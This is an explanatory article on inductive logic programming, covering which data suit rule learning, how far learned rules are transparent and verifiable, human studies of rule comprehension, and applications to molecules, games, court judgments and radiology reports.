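# The limits of symbolic learning: which data suit it, and how far its transparency reaches

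## What is logic-based learning, and what must it be given?

Logic-based learning is a branch of machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules. Its main form, inductive logic programming (ILP), starts from examples stated as plain facts, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob", and searches for if-then rules that account for them. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and researchers have since used it in drug design and ecology, and to write small computer programs automatically. An ILP system produces a short text in a formal language, rather than the long list of numerical weights that a neural network learns. People can read that text, which supporters of ILP often cite as a reason to trust it more than a neural network.

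Before the method can learn, however, someone has to state the examples as facts, add further facts about the things in them, choose the vocabulary for both, and decide what form the rules may take.

### Facts, rules and programs

A predicate is a named property or relation. The predicate `parent(X, Y)`, for instance, means that X is a parent of Y. Capital letters are variables, and lower-case words name particular things. A fact applies a predicate to particular things, as in `parent(ann, bob)`. A rule has a head and a body, with the symbol `:-` between them:

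```
connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y).
```

The symbol means "if" and the comma means "and". So X is connected to Y if an edge runs from X to Y (the first rule), or if an edge runs from X to some Z that is connected to Y (the second rule). A logic program is a set of such rules and facts.

A program entails a fact when the fact must be true if everything in the program is true. For simple programs, a computer can check this by applying the rules repeatedly until no new facts appear. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) run the two rules above on three edges that form a loop, from a to b, b to c and c back to a. Each of the first three rounds yields three new `connected` facts, and then the process stops. Anything the program does not entail usually counts as false.

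### The learning task

ILP runs this process backwards. The conclusions are known and the rules are missing. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, state the standard version of the task with three sets. B is the background knowledge, the facts and rules that a person gives the learner. E⁺ is a set of positive examples, facts that the learned rules should produce, and E⁻ is a set of negative examples, which they should not produce. The learner must find a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that

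- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is *complete*), and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is *consistent*).

The sign ⊨ means "entails". A single mislabelled example can make both conditions impossible to meet with any sensible rule, so most working systems relax them. Aleph, a widely used system, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. Relaxing the conditions in this way allows for errors in the examples, but most systems still assume the background knowledge is free of error.

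A small family is enough to show the strict version at work. Let B contain four facts:

```
parent(ann, bob).    parent(bob, carl).
parent(bob, dora).   parent(dora, emil).
```

The positive examples are `grandparent(ann, carl)` and `grandparent(bob, emil)`. The negative examples are `grandparent(ann, bob)` and `grandparent(carl, ann)`. The candidate rules all have the head `grandparent(X, Y)` but differ in their bodies.

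| Body of the candidate rule | Meaning | Positives missed | Negatives entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parent(X, Y)` | X is a parent of Y | both | (ann, bob) |
| `parent(X, Z), parent(W, Y)` | X has a child and Y has a parent | none | (ann, bob) |
| `parent(Y, Z), parent(Z, X)` | Y is a grandparent of X | both | (carl, ann) |
| `parent(X, Z), parent(Z, W), parent(W, Y)` | X is a great-grandparent of Y | both | none |
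| `parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)` | X is a parent of a parent of Y | none | none |

Only the last candidate fits all the examples. For (ann, carl) the value Z = bob makes both conditions true, and for (bob, emil) Z = dora does. For (ann, bob) the only possible Z is bob, and B has no fact `parent(bob, bob)`. For (carl, ann) there is no possible Z, because Carl has no children. The rule also entails `grandparent(ann, dora)`, which is correct but was not among the examples.

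A real learner rules out many candidates without testing them. Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the set of facts it entails, so if `parent(X, Y)` misses (ann, carl), every longer version of that rule misses it too. Similarly, if a rule entails a negative example, so does every more general rule. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes a system named Popper that relies on this. Popper generates a hypothesis, tests it against the examples, turns any failure into a constraint that rules out related hypotheses, and repeats.

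The choice of examples matters a lot when there are so few. Without the negative example `grandparent(ann, bob)`, the second candidate in the table would also have passed, although it makes everyone with a child a grandparent of everyone with a parent. Many ILP systems prefer the shortest program that fits, but that would not have decided between these two rules, which are equally long.

### What the person decides in advance

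In this example, a person supplied much of the answer before the search began by choosing to record the `parent` relation. If they had recorded addresses or dates of birth instead, the system could not have learned a rule for `grandparent`. Cropper and Dumančić give a similar case with lists. A system can learn to find the last letter of a word if it has a predicate for "the list without its first element", but most systems cannot compensate if the user leaves that predicate out. Supplying every predicate that might be useful does not solve the problem, because each extra one enlarges the space of possible programs, and irrelevant ones make learning worse in practice. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) compares writing good background knowledge to feature engineering, the older practice in which experts decide by hand which measurements to give a statistical model.

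The person also restricts the form of the rules. The name for such restrictions is *language bias*, and without them the space of possible programs is infinite. One common type, the mode declaration, lists the predicates that may appear in a rule, the types of their arguments and how often each may occur. A user might allow `parent` twice in a body, for example, and only between persons. Another type is the metarule, a rule with blanks where the predicates should go. The "chain" metarule is

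```
P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B).
```

and the learner has to find predicates for P, Q and R. In the family above, P is `grandparent` and the only background predicate is `parent`. Setting aside rules that refer back to `grandparent` itself, one candidate remains, and it is the right one. So a user who supplies the chain metarule here has supplied nearly the whole solution.

Learning theory gives a reason for such narrow limits. The Blumer bound implies that searching a smaller space tends to produce fewer errors than searching a larger one, as long as both contain the correct program. But it is hard to know whether the smaller space contains it. Cropper and Dumančić, who both build ILP systems, think that Metagol, a system that relies on metarules, is extremely efficient with suitable metarules and "almost useless" without them. They also think the need for a near-perfect language bias is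 holding back the whole field.

Predicate invention is the main attempt to reduce this dependence. The learner introduces a predicate that nobody supplied and defines it in terms of the predicates it has. Suppose the background facts use `mother` and `father` in place of `parent`. Without invention, a learner needs four rules for `grandparent`, one for each combination of mother and father. With invention it can produce three shorter ones:

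```
grandparent(X, Y) :- new1(X, Z), new1(Z, Y).
new1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
new1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

The number of predicates to read falls from twelve to seven. The new predicate `new1` plainly means "parent", but a human has to notice this because the system only generates a label. Invention is also hard to automate because it is unclear when a new predicate is worth having or how many arguments it should take. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues found that most systems that can invent predicates still need a user to supply metarules or specify those arguments. An invented predicate is shorthand for a combination of the given ones, so it cannot add information to the original facts.

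### Why an image stored as facts is still not symbolic

It might seem that any data can meet the entry conditions, since a computer can rewrite any file as a list of facts. Consider a greyscale image of a handwritten seven, 28 pixels high and 28 wide. This is the format of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One fact per pixel gives 784 facts of the form `pixel(image, row, column, brightness)`, with brightness running from 0 to 255. Part of one row might be:

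```
pixel(img1, 7, 12, 0).
pixel(img1, 7, 13, 181).
pixel(img1, 7, 14, 254).
```

An ILP system will accept these as facts. If the whole image moves one pixel to the right, a human reader still sees the same digit, but the brightness 181 now belongs to column 14 and the brightness 254 to column 15. Facts about the blank margins stay the same, because one blank pixel replaces another. Most of the facts along the edges of the pen stroke change, and those are the ones that make the image a seven.

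A rule that names exact positions and brightnesses will therefore fit one image and fail on a similar one. With addition as a background predicate, a rule can refer to a bright pixel and the pixel to its right anywhere in the image, so it still applies when the digit is shifted. Numerical thresholds can replace exact brightness values, though they raise problems of their own. But sevens also differ in slant, thickness, the curve of the top stroke and whether they have a crossbar, and each variation requires more conditions or more rules. A long enough program could cover every seven in a training set by listing cases, but no short rule over pixel facts identifies sevens in general.

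Predicate invention doesn't solve this problem. The learner could easily define `seven` with invented predicates such as `horizontal_stroke` and `diagonal_stroke`, but it would first have to define a stroke in terms of brightness values, and that definition would have to cover the same variation.

Pixels as such are not the obstacle. Hocquette and Cropper (2024), in *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*, applied an ILP system to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one small coloured grid turns into another. They stored each grid as facts of the form `in(X, Y, C)`, meaning that the cell in row X and column Y has colour C, which is almost exactly the format of the digit example. In one puzzle the input has a coloured column down its left side, and the output adds a red diagonal and a yellow bottom row. Three rules describe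 the change. Coloured cells keep their colour, empty cells in the last row become yellow, and empty cells whose row and column numbers add up to the height plus one become red. Even the rule for the diagonal fits on one line:

```
out(X, Y, red) :- empty(X, Y), height(X+Y-1).
```

All three work for a grid of any height. They can be this short because the designer built the puzzle out of cells, colours and positions, so the facts and the solution use the same terms. With an image of a handwritten seven, the facts are pixel values, such as the brightness of row 7, column 13, and people don't think about those when they write a seven.

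Vocabulary can make the same difference when the data are plainly symbolic. Hocquette and Cropper also studied inserting a letter at the third position of a list. A program that handles the list as a whole needs a sequence of at least eight operations. If each list element is represented as a separate fact, three rules with at most three conditions each are enough.

*Symbolic data*, whatever their file format, are already stated as facts in a vocabulary in which short rules can express the target. *Pre-symbolic data*, such as pixels, sound samples or raw sensor readings, must be interpreted before anyone can state useful facts about them. Both definitions depend on the target. The 784 pixel facts are symbolic if the question is whether the top left corner is black, and pre-symbolic if the question is which digit the image shows. "Short" is a matter of degree, so some cases are borderline.

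A single extra predicate could make any data symbolic. For example, if the background knowledge contained `shows_digit(img1, 7)`, the rule for `seven` would be trivial, but something would still have to look at the image and produce that fact.

### Two stages: from input to facts, from facts to answer

Let x be a raw input, z a set of facts about it and y the final answer. A function g turns x into z, and a function h turns z into y, so the complete system computes y = h(g(x)). If the task is to add handwritten digits, x might be a row of three images, z the facts that they show 1, 2 and 3, and y the number 6. The function h consists of the background knowledge B and the learned rules H, and it returns y when B ∪ H ∪ z ⊨ y.

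This division comes from research on neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit logical rules. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) set out the problem of learning two things at once: an unknown mapping from raw data to the basic concepts of a logical theory, and the rules missing from that theory. Dai and Muggleton (2020) make the same split in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*. Their g is a neural network for perception that assigns a probability to each possible z given x, and their h is a logic program. The training examples contain only x and y, not z. Even the correct z may not determine the rules, because 1, 2 and 3 give 6 whether the program adds or multiplies them.

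With symbolic data, g has been applied before the learner starts. In the family example, a person applied it by writing down that Ann is a parent of Bob. For pre-symbolic data, Cropper and Dumančić wrote in 2022 that the usual approach is to train a network to recognise the digits first and then pass its output to the ILP system as background knowledge. They called learning both stages together perhaps the biggest challenge in the field.

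## Why are learned rules thought to be transparent?

The case for transparency is about h, the step from facts to an answer. If a program counts Ann as a grandparent of Carl, the explanation is the rule `grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)`, together with the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Carl. A neural network reaches its answer by multiplying and adding thousands or billions of weights, and people usually can't say what any one of them means.

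For the short derivation to explain the answer fully, four premises have to hold:

- Each predicate has a known meaning. The reader knows, for example, whether `parent` includes adoptive parents.
- The input facts are true. Ann really is a parent of Bob.
- The rules are few enough and short enough for a person to follow.
- The program that the person reads is the program that runs, and not a summary or translation of it.

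Each premise can fail on its own. If someone entered the wrong parent for Carl, the answer is wrong even though the derivation is valid. If the records list legal guardians under `parent`, a reader will follow every step and still misunderstand the result. Researchers disagree about how much a predicate's name proves about its meaning.

### Simulatability and decomposability

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which is extra information extracted from a model afterwards. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work out its answer by hand in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if a person can state what each of its parts means. Lipton also applies transparency to the training algorithm.

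The grandparent rule has both properties, but a program can have one without the other. A program with 5,000 rules over well-named predicates is decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. A reader can easily simulate a two-rule program over predicates called `p1` and `q2` by matching symbols, without knowing what the program is about. Neither definition requires logic. For example, a person with a pocket calculator can simulate a network with three weights.

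The size of the input matters too. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists small decision trees, linear regressions and rule sets as examples of simulatable models, but only when the input has few separate values. The program for `connected` has just two rules, yet checking by hand whether two points are connected in a network of a million edges could take years.

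### How ILP compares with deep learning on safety

*Safe Learning Agents*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, defines safe learning agents as those whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. Because rules are readable, it recommends building such agents with ILP and similar methods rather than with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

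Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2021) examined the idea in more detail in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, comparing ILP, property by property, with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They call a system safe when its goals are specified correctly, it acts on them robustly, and people have good reason to believe both.

**Specification.** A user of ILP can write a requirement into the background knowledge B. If B states that nobody is their own grandparent, a learner that respects B will reject any hypothesis H that contradicts this. Leech and colleagues call H weakly consistent if it does not contradict B (B ∧ H ⊭ False), and strongly consistent if adding the positive examples E⁺ causes no contradiction either (B ∧ H ∧ E⁺ ⊭ False). Deep learning mostly offers softer constraints, such as a training penalty that makes violations rarer but does not rule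 them out.

This guarantee has several gaps. Systems that tolerate errors in the examples treat a requirement stated through examples as a preference. Probabilistic versions of ILP can violate even weak consistency, and a system with an incomplete search may miss a program that meets the requirement. Some requirements are also very hard to write in logic, such as visual concepts, where learned definitions have outperformed hand-written ones, and human values, which vary between people and depend on context.

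If a user renames every predicate consistently, changes the variable letters or enters an example twice, an ILP system should learn the same program. But the order of the examples can matter, because a system such as Metagol may find a different fitting program first. Changing what the examples mean can alter the result completely. If someone mistakenly marks `grandparent(ann, bob)` as a positive example in the family from the previous section, the correct rule no longer fits. The only one of the five candidate rules that does fit makes everyone with a child a grandparent of everyone with a parent. Neural networks often tolerate small changes to an input but are vulnerable to adversarial ones, which are designed to fool them.

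**Control of inductive bias.** Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalise beyond its examples. Besides the language bias, an ILP user can set the maximum program length and the order of the search. A deep learning engineer chooses the network's architecture, but researchers have a poor understanding of why training favours some solutions over others. ILP's strong bias helps it learn from small datasets. But Leech and colleagues warn that heavily customising the bias comes close to writing the solution by hand, as supplying the chain metarule did for `grandparent`.

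### Verifying and editing a two-rule program

Verification means proving that a model meets a requirement in every case, including cases that nobody has tested. Suppose an ILP system has learned two rules for a warehouse:

```
hazardous(P) :- contains(P, S), toxic(S).
locked(R) :- stored(P, R), hazardous(P).
```

A product is hazardous if it contains a toxic substance, and a room is locked if it stores a hazardous product. The safety officer requires every room that stores a product containing a toxic substance to be locked, which follows from the two rules together but is not written directly in either.

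Resolution, a standard proof method, can settle the matter. It combines two statements by cancelling something that one asserts and the other denies. To prove the requirement, we add its negation to the program and look for a contradiction. The negation is that some room r1 stores a product p1, that p1 contains a toxic substance s1, and that r1 is not locked. Then:

1. Since r1 is not locked, the second rule implies that it stores no hazardous product.
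2. It does store p1, so p1 is not hazardous.
3. By the first rule, p1 therefore contains no toxic substance.
4. It does contain s1, so s1 is not toxic.
5. But s1 is toxic, which is a contradiction.

The requirement therefore holds for any rooms, products and substances the program may meet.

Now suppose the officer also wants a lock on every room that stores a flammable product. The negation is that r1 stores a flammable product p1 and is not locked. The same reasoning shows that p1 contains no toxic substance, but this leads to no contradiction. The program therefore fails the requirement, and the failed proof provides a counterexample, an unlocked room with a flammable, non-toxic product.

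The repair is a single line:

```
locked(R) :- stored(P, R), flammable(P).
```

With this third rule, the check succeeds. Leech and colleagues point out that adding the requirement itself is the smallest possible edit, as long as the program stays consistent. If the training examples include an unlocked room full of hand sanitiser, which is flammable, the new rule contradicts that example, and the officer has to narrow the rule or drop the example. Still, she can see exactly what she has changed. If she trained a neural network further instead, she would have much less control over what else changed.

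Verification also has limits. The general problem is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. The resolution check works for requirements in Datalog, a restricted language of rules without compound terms such as lists. It also works for some requirements beyond Datalog, but these take much more computation. Even so, the authors think checking an ILP program is often easy in practice. For networks, they reported in 2021 that exact methods could handle thousands of units and approximate ones about 100,000.

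Prohibitions need an extra assumption. Our two original rules give conditions for locking a room but none for leaving it open, so resolution on the rules alone can't prove that a room containing only bread stays unlocked. That requires the usual convention that anything the program does not entail is false. The proof also takes the facts as given. If nobody recorded that a solvent is toxic, its room may stay open even though the proof is valid.

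Leech and colleagues assess the interpretability of ILP in Lipton's terms. They consider ILP programs decomposable because each human-supplied predicate has an intuitive explanation. An invented predicate may be counter-intuitive, but it still has a readable definition. The learning process is also more transparent than in deep learning, since each step is a symbolic change, such as dropping a condition from a rule. A person could in principle follow these steps, but not when there are thousands. Whether people can simulate the finished program is an empirical question.

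### Can people apply the rules they read?

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. Readable output therefore meets the ultra-strong standard only if it improves people's performance.

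In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first experiments on this. They defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

Their first experiment tested what makes a program easy to understand. The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They read four programs about family relations and answered seven questions on each. The target predicate was always called `p`, and for some participants `mother` and `father` also had meaningless names. The researchers asked everyone to suggest a suitable name for `p`.

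| Program | Participants who named it correctly | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

People who recognised the concept scored higher on every program, and meaningful names for the family relations helped. It is unclear whether recognising the concept raised scores, since answering the questions well may also have helped people recognise it.

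A program's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. The ancestor program has only four short rules, but one or two of them refer back to `ancestor` itself, and participants found it the hardest. An invented predicate, `p`, shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. This seemed to help only when the other names were meaningless and participants had not yet thought about a name for `p`, and the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Everyone saw the ancestor program last, so tiredness may have contributed to its low scores.

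The second experiment tested Michie's criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem and had Metagol learn the rules from a few examples. Of 43 students with a good background in Prolog, 22 first tried to find the rule themselves. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that person out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterward.

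The rules themselves probably account for most of this improvement, though practice on the first test might explain some of it. The remaining 21 students, who did an unrelated task before reading the rules, still averaged 4.33, and the difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 16 people for this kind of result. A pilot that Muggleton and colleagues ran to check their materials had the same number of participants, but the main evidence is the larger experiment.

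The result is encouraging, but it comes from a test of one small concept with readers who already knew the language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls this work the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Later trials have had more mixed results.

### When explanations help and when they harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a strategy for the Island Game. This game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but its nine squares appear as territories on three islands so that players would not recognise it. An ILP system learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The researchers turned these rules into text and pictures, with some manual adjustment.

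The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to the average. Half saw only the correct moves during training, and the other half also saw the explanations. The explanations helped with positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028). They made no difference for one-move wins, and for three-move wins the people who received them did worse afterwards (p = 0.005).

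The rules learned for winning a game suggest why such rules are thought to be transparent. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two "pairs" and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule works because the opponent can block only one of the pairs. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and expands to seven rules in total.

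Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One concerns how much a person can learn. If a program has n rules with at most j conditions each, built from m metarules and p predicates, they estimate the number of possible programs as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. That gives about a thousand programs for two rules, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. The written answers suggested that online participants could describe about two rules and a small group of students about four. A theory that exceeds the limit should do harm, because people learn only part of it.

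The other limit is the effort of applying a rule. The researchers count the symbols a person would have to process to reach an answer, and compare the total with the effort of solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. An explanation that saves no effort should not help. The one-move case, where the learned rule amounts to "make a move that wins", fits this prediction.

The window is a plausible account, but the researchers estimated its limits from the same participants whose results it explains. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already knew the game. In the Island Game, the performance comparison among students included only nine people and showed no significant effect.

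Teaching order may also matter. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants did better when they learned to merge before learning to sort, and machine-learned explanations helped them improve their strategies. This suggests that a program too large to absorb at once may still be teachable in parts.

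A more recent trial did not find a general benefit. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used an ILP system to learn a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the possible locations. Large language models then translated the learned program into plain English. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts.

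In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32) or two related problems involving water pipes (p = 0.85) and ordered lists (p = 0.41). In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits but the language models' explanations did not, and the authors suspect these were too long for the task. In a separate comparison, on the game and sorting tasks from the earlier studies, three language models rated explanations produced in this way above the hand-written templates, though two of the three had also helped to write explanations.

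These later trials provide little evidence about how well people read programs directly, since participants saw text or pictures derived from the rules. Such a translation may be easier to use, but people are then not reading the program that runs. Only the 2018 experiments showed participants the learned program itself, and those participants had all studied Prolog.

### The limits that the 2021 authors set

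Leech and colleagues note that ILP lags behind deep learning on most tasks, and that deep learning now dominates fields where ILP once did well, such as chemistry and protein structure prediction. They do not conclude that ILP should replace deep learning. Some of the gap may reflect differences in investment. They counted about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide, against roughly 420 at a single deep learning laboratory.

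They are more concerned about the range of problems ILP can handle. Its transparency helps only when the data are already symbolic. Many human concepts also seem to depend on continuous features or on similarity to remembered examples, so rules alone may not capture them.

The authors therefore suggest a narrower role for ILP, in which people supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and an ILP system turns them into explicit rules. People could then check and edit the rules before passing them as requirements to another learning system that accepts logical statements.

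Combining ILP with a neural network would widen the range of data it can use, but Leech and colleagues found that existing combinations tend to lose the safety properties that made ILP attractive. In the warehouse, for instance, a network might read product labels from photographs and supply the `contains` facts. The five-step proof would still be valid, but its conclusion could be wrong if the network misread a label.

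## Which domains have data in symbolic form?

A domain has symbolic data when someone has already done g, the step from raw input to facts. Source code, formal mathematics and board games need little of this work because their objects are already symbols. Chemists, clerks and courts do it by writing down some features of the world in an agreed vocabulary and ignoring the rest. Photographs, speech and most sensors provide only measurements.

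| Domain | Entities | Relations | Who fixed the vocabulary | What the recording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Symbols by construction** | | | | |
| Source code | functions, variables | calls, assigns | designers of the language | what the program is for |
| Formal mathematics | terms, statements | equals, follows from | authors of the proof system | why a proof works, which results matter |
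| Board games | players, pieces, squares | occupies, may move to | inventor of the game | what makes a position strong |
| Puzzle grids | cells, colours | position, adjacency | puzzle designer | the shapes a solver sees in the cells |
| **Recorded by convention** | | | | |
| Molecular graphs | atoms, bonds | bonded to | chemists | movement, surroundings, often 3D shape |
| Knowledge graphs | people, places, works | born in, capital of | editors of the database | true facts that nobody entered |
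| Event logs | users, cases, actions | did, happened before | software designers | work done outside the system |
| Coded health records | patients, diagnoses, drugs | diagnosed with, takes | coding bodies, hospitals | doubt, severity, conditions nobody tested for |
| Statutes and judgments | persons, acts, objects | took, injured, owns | legislators, courts | the exact limits of vague terms |
| **Measurements only** | | | | |
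| Photographs, speech, sensors | pixels, samples, readings | position, time | nobody, beyond the units | the objects, words and events themselves |

As with pixels, how well rules work on source code also depends on the question. Short rules can find every function that calls another one, but it is much harder to write rules that decide whether a program does what its users want.

The last column matters because a rule learner cannot recover what nobody recorded. Most learners treat a missing fact as false, so a person with no spouse listed in a knowledge graph counts as unmarried. If a nurse gives a drug at noon but logs it at one o'clock, the log may show the drug being given after the reaction it caused.

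### Molecules

A molecular graph describes a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and these translate directly into facts such as `atom(m1, a1, carbon)` and `bond(m1, a1, a2, double)`. This suits ILP well, because molecules vary in size and a table with fixed columns has no natural place for a pattern such as "a ring next to a double bond".

The classic test is the mutagenesis dataset, which records how strongly each of 230 nitro compounds causes mutations in bacteria. In 1996, Ross King, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave Progol, an early ILP system, the atoms and bonds of each compound. Earlier researchers had split the compounds into 188 that suited regression and 42 that did not. On the 188, Progol's rules were as accurate as the best statistical and neural models of the time, without the special variables that experts had designed for those models. On the other 42, Progol was significantly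 more accurate than regression or a neural network. It also found a structural warning sign of mutagenicity that a chemist could look for in a drawing of the molecule.

However, forty-two compounds is a small sample, and the neural networks of 1996 needed a fixed list of numbers as input. Today's graph neural networks can start from the same atoms and bonds as Progol. They assign a list of numbers to each atom, repeatedly update each list using those of the neighbouring atoms, and then combine all the lists into a prediction. Deep learning now leads in chemistry, as Leech and colleagues already noted in 2021, so the symbolic form of the data has not kept ILP ahead. One likely reason is that many chemical properties depend on many small, graded effects, which are hard to state as a few rules.

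The graph is also incomplete. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but be mirror images of each other, with different effects in the body. Unless the chemist adds a mark to distinguish them, no rule over the graph can tell them apart.

### Learning the rules of a game from play

Games avoid this problem because they consist only of pieces and squares. In the general game playing competition, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019), in *Inductive general game playing*, reversed the task, so the learner sees records of play and must find the rules. They built a dataset from 50 games, including Sudoku, checkers and Connect Four.

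Rock paper scissors shows what the learner has to work with. The background facts state which object beats which, for example `beats(paper, stone)`. They also state that player 1 chose stone, player 2 chose paper, and the game is at step 0. The positive examples state that player 2 then has one point, player 1 has none, and the game is at step 1. The negative examples list other scores and steps, such as two points for player 2. Nothing in the data mentions winning. The learner has to invent that concept, in a rule such as

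```
wins(P) :- does(P, A), does(Q, B), distinct(P, Q), beats(A, B).
```

and then learn that a winner's score goes up by one. It also needs rules for losing and drawing, when the score stays the same.

Cropper and colleagues tested four ILP systems. ILASP, which can learn rules with exceptions, did best, solving 40% of the tasks perfectly. Metagol solved 34%, Aleph 18% and ASPAL 10%. Partial success was more common. ILASP scored 86% on a measure that averages accuracy over positive and negative examples, but a simple method that compares each case with the most similar known ones scored 80%. Rules that are 86% accurate still don't describe the game correctly. These results show where the field stood in 2019, before newer systems such as Popper.

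The main difficulty was the vocabulary. Earlier work on Sudoku had given the learner predicates for "same row" and "same column", and a study of chess had supplied one for "in check". The 2019 dataset contains only the competition's basic terms, such as the contents of a cell. To learn who has won at Connect Four, a system must first work out what rows, columns and diagonals are, and then what a line is. The reference solution for the game's goal uses 14 rules and 72 literals (the individual statements in the rules). Without the intermediate concepts, it would need more than 400.

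The facts of a game also have to be recorded as symbolic statements. Cropper and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned board games from video. It had to turn each sequence of pixels into statements about the board before it could look for rules.

### Court judgments

Law seems well suited to rule learning because statutes are already written as conditions and consequences. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) translated parts of the Italian Criminal Code into logic by hand and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments. One hand-written rule classifies snatching an object as snatch theft unless the act involves violence against the person, which makes it robbery. ILASP learned the rule that a person who slaps someone else causes them damage from one of the judgments.

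The facts for each case came from the judgment, so a court had already decided which evidence to believe. The researchers then added their own interpretations. In one case, a man held a woman's head still while taking her earrings, and the court called it robbery. The difference between robbery and snatch theft depends partly on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body, which the law does not measure. The researchers judged the earrings to be tightly attached because they lock onto the earlobes, and encoded this as the number 4. Their judgment is sensible, but a reader of the program sees only the number and not the interpretation behind it.

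When a term is vague, the program can instead try each possible level of attachment and return the outcome for each. A lawyer can then add evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and its owner, to rule out some levels.

Sometimes courts disagree. In 2008, Italy's Court of Cassation classified neck pain as an illness, which means that causing it can count as personal injury. In 2022, a court in Bari ruled that it was merely pain. One legal principle favours the later ruling and another favours the higher court, so Dovier and colleagues have the program report a contradiction. No choice of vocabulary would remove this conflict, because it comes from the law rather than the encoding.

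ILASP's contribution is less clear. The researchers supplied about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. For theft and robbery, they wrote out the 11 candidate rules that ILASP could choose from. For beatings and personal injury, they tried both a hand-written list of 21 candidates, which took 0.24 seconds, and a list of 93,996 that the system generated, which took about nine minutes. Automatic generation for the other groups with hand-written lists would have exceeded the computer's memory. The experiments measured running time but not accuracy on new cases, so they show that ILASP can find rules that fit past judgments but not whether those rules would predict new ones.

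Earlier in the project, Dreossi (2025) wrote in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* that laws "can be easily translated into logic rules". The 2026 paper, however, describes manual encoding as a potential bottleneck. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to encode tight attachment, it defined this as the thief's control over the object, and then defined control in terms of physical attachment.

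### A radiologist's report

In medicine, a human expert often does the perception. A single slice of a CT scan typically contains 512 by 512 brightness values, or 262,144 in total, and a chest scan may have hundreds of slices. A radiologist looks at them and writes that there is a 9 mm nodule with a spiculated (spiky) edge in the right upper lobe. In a made-up but realistic encoding, that becomes:

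```
nodule(scan1, n1).             diameter_mm(n1, 9).
location(n1, right_upper).     margin(n1, spiculated).
```

A rule learner could use many such reports to learn when doctors refer patients for a biopsy. It might learn that a patient needs a referral if a scan shows a nodule with a spiculated edge. This rule is short, and any doctor could check it. Learning a threshold for the nodule's diameter raises the separate problem of continuous numbers.

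But the hard part of the decision is now whether to record `margin(n1, spiculated)`. Another radiologist might describe the same edge as irregular, and the rule would no longer apply. There is also no obvious way to express "possibly" or "cannot exclude" in a plain fact. Omissions are ambiguous too. If a report does not mention enlarged lymph nodes, the radiologist may have seen none or may have been concentrating on something else. A learner that treats missing facts as false will handle both cases as if there were none.

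The learned program also can't take a scan as input. A hospital that uses it still needs a radiologist or a neural network to write a report on each new scan. Symbolic training data are therefore not enough if new cases will arrive as images.

### Why symbolic data are not enough

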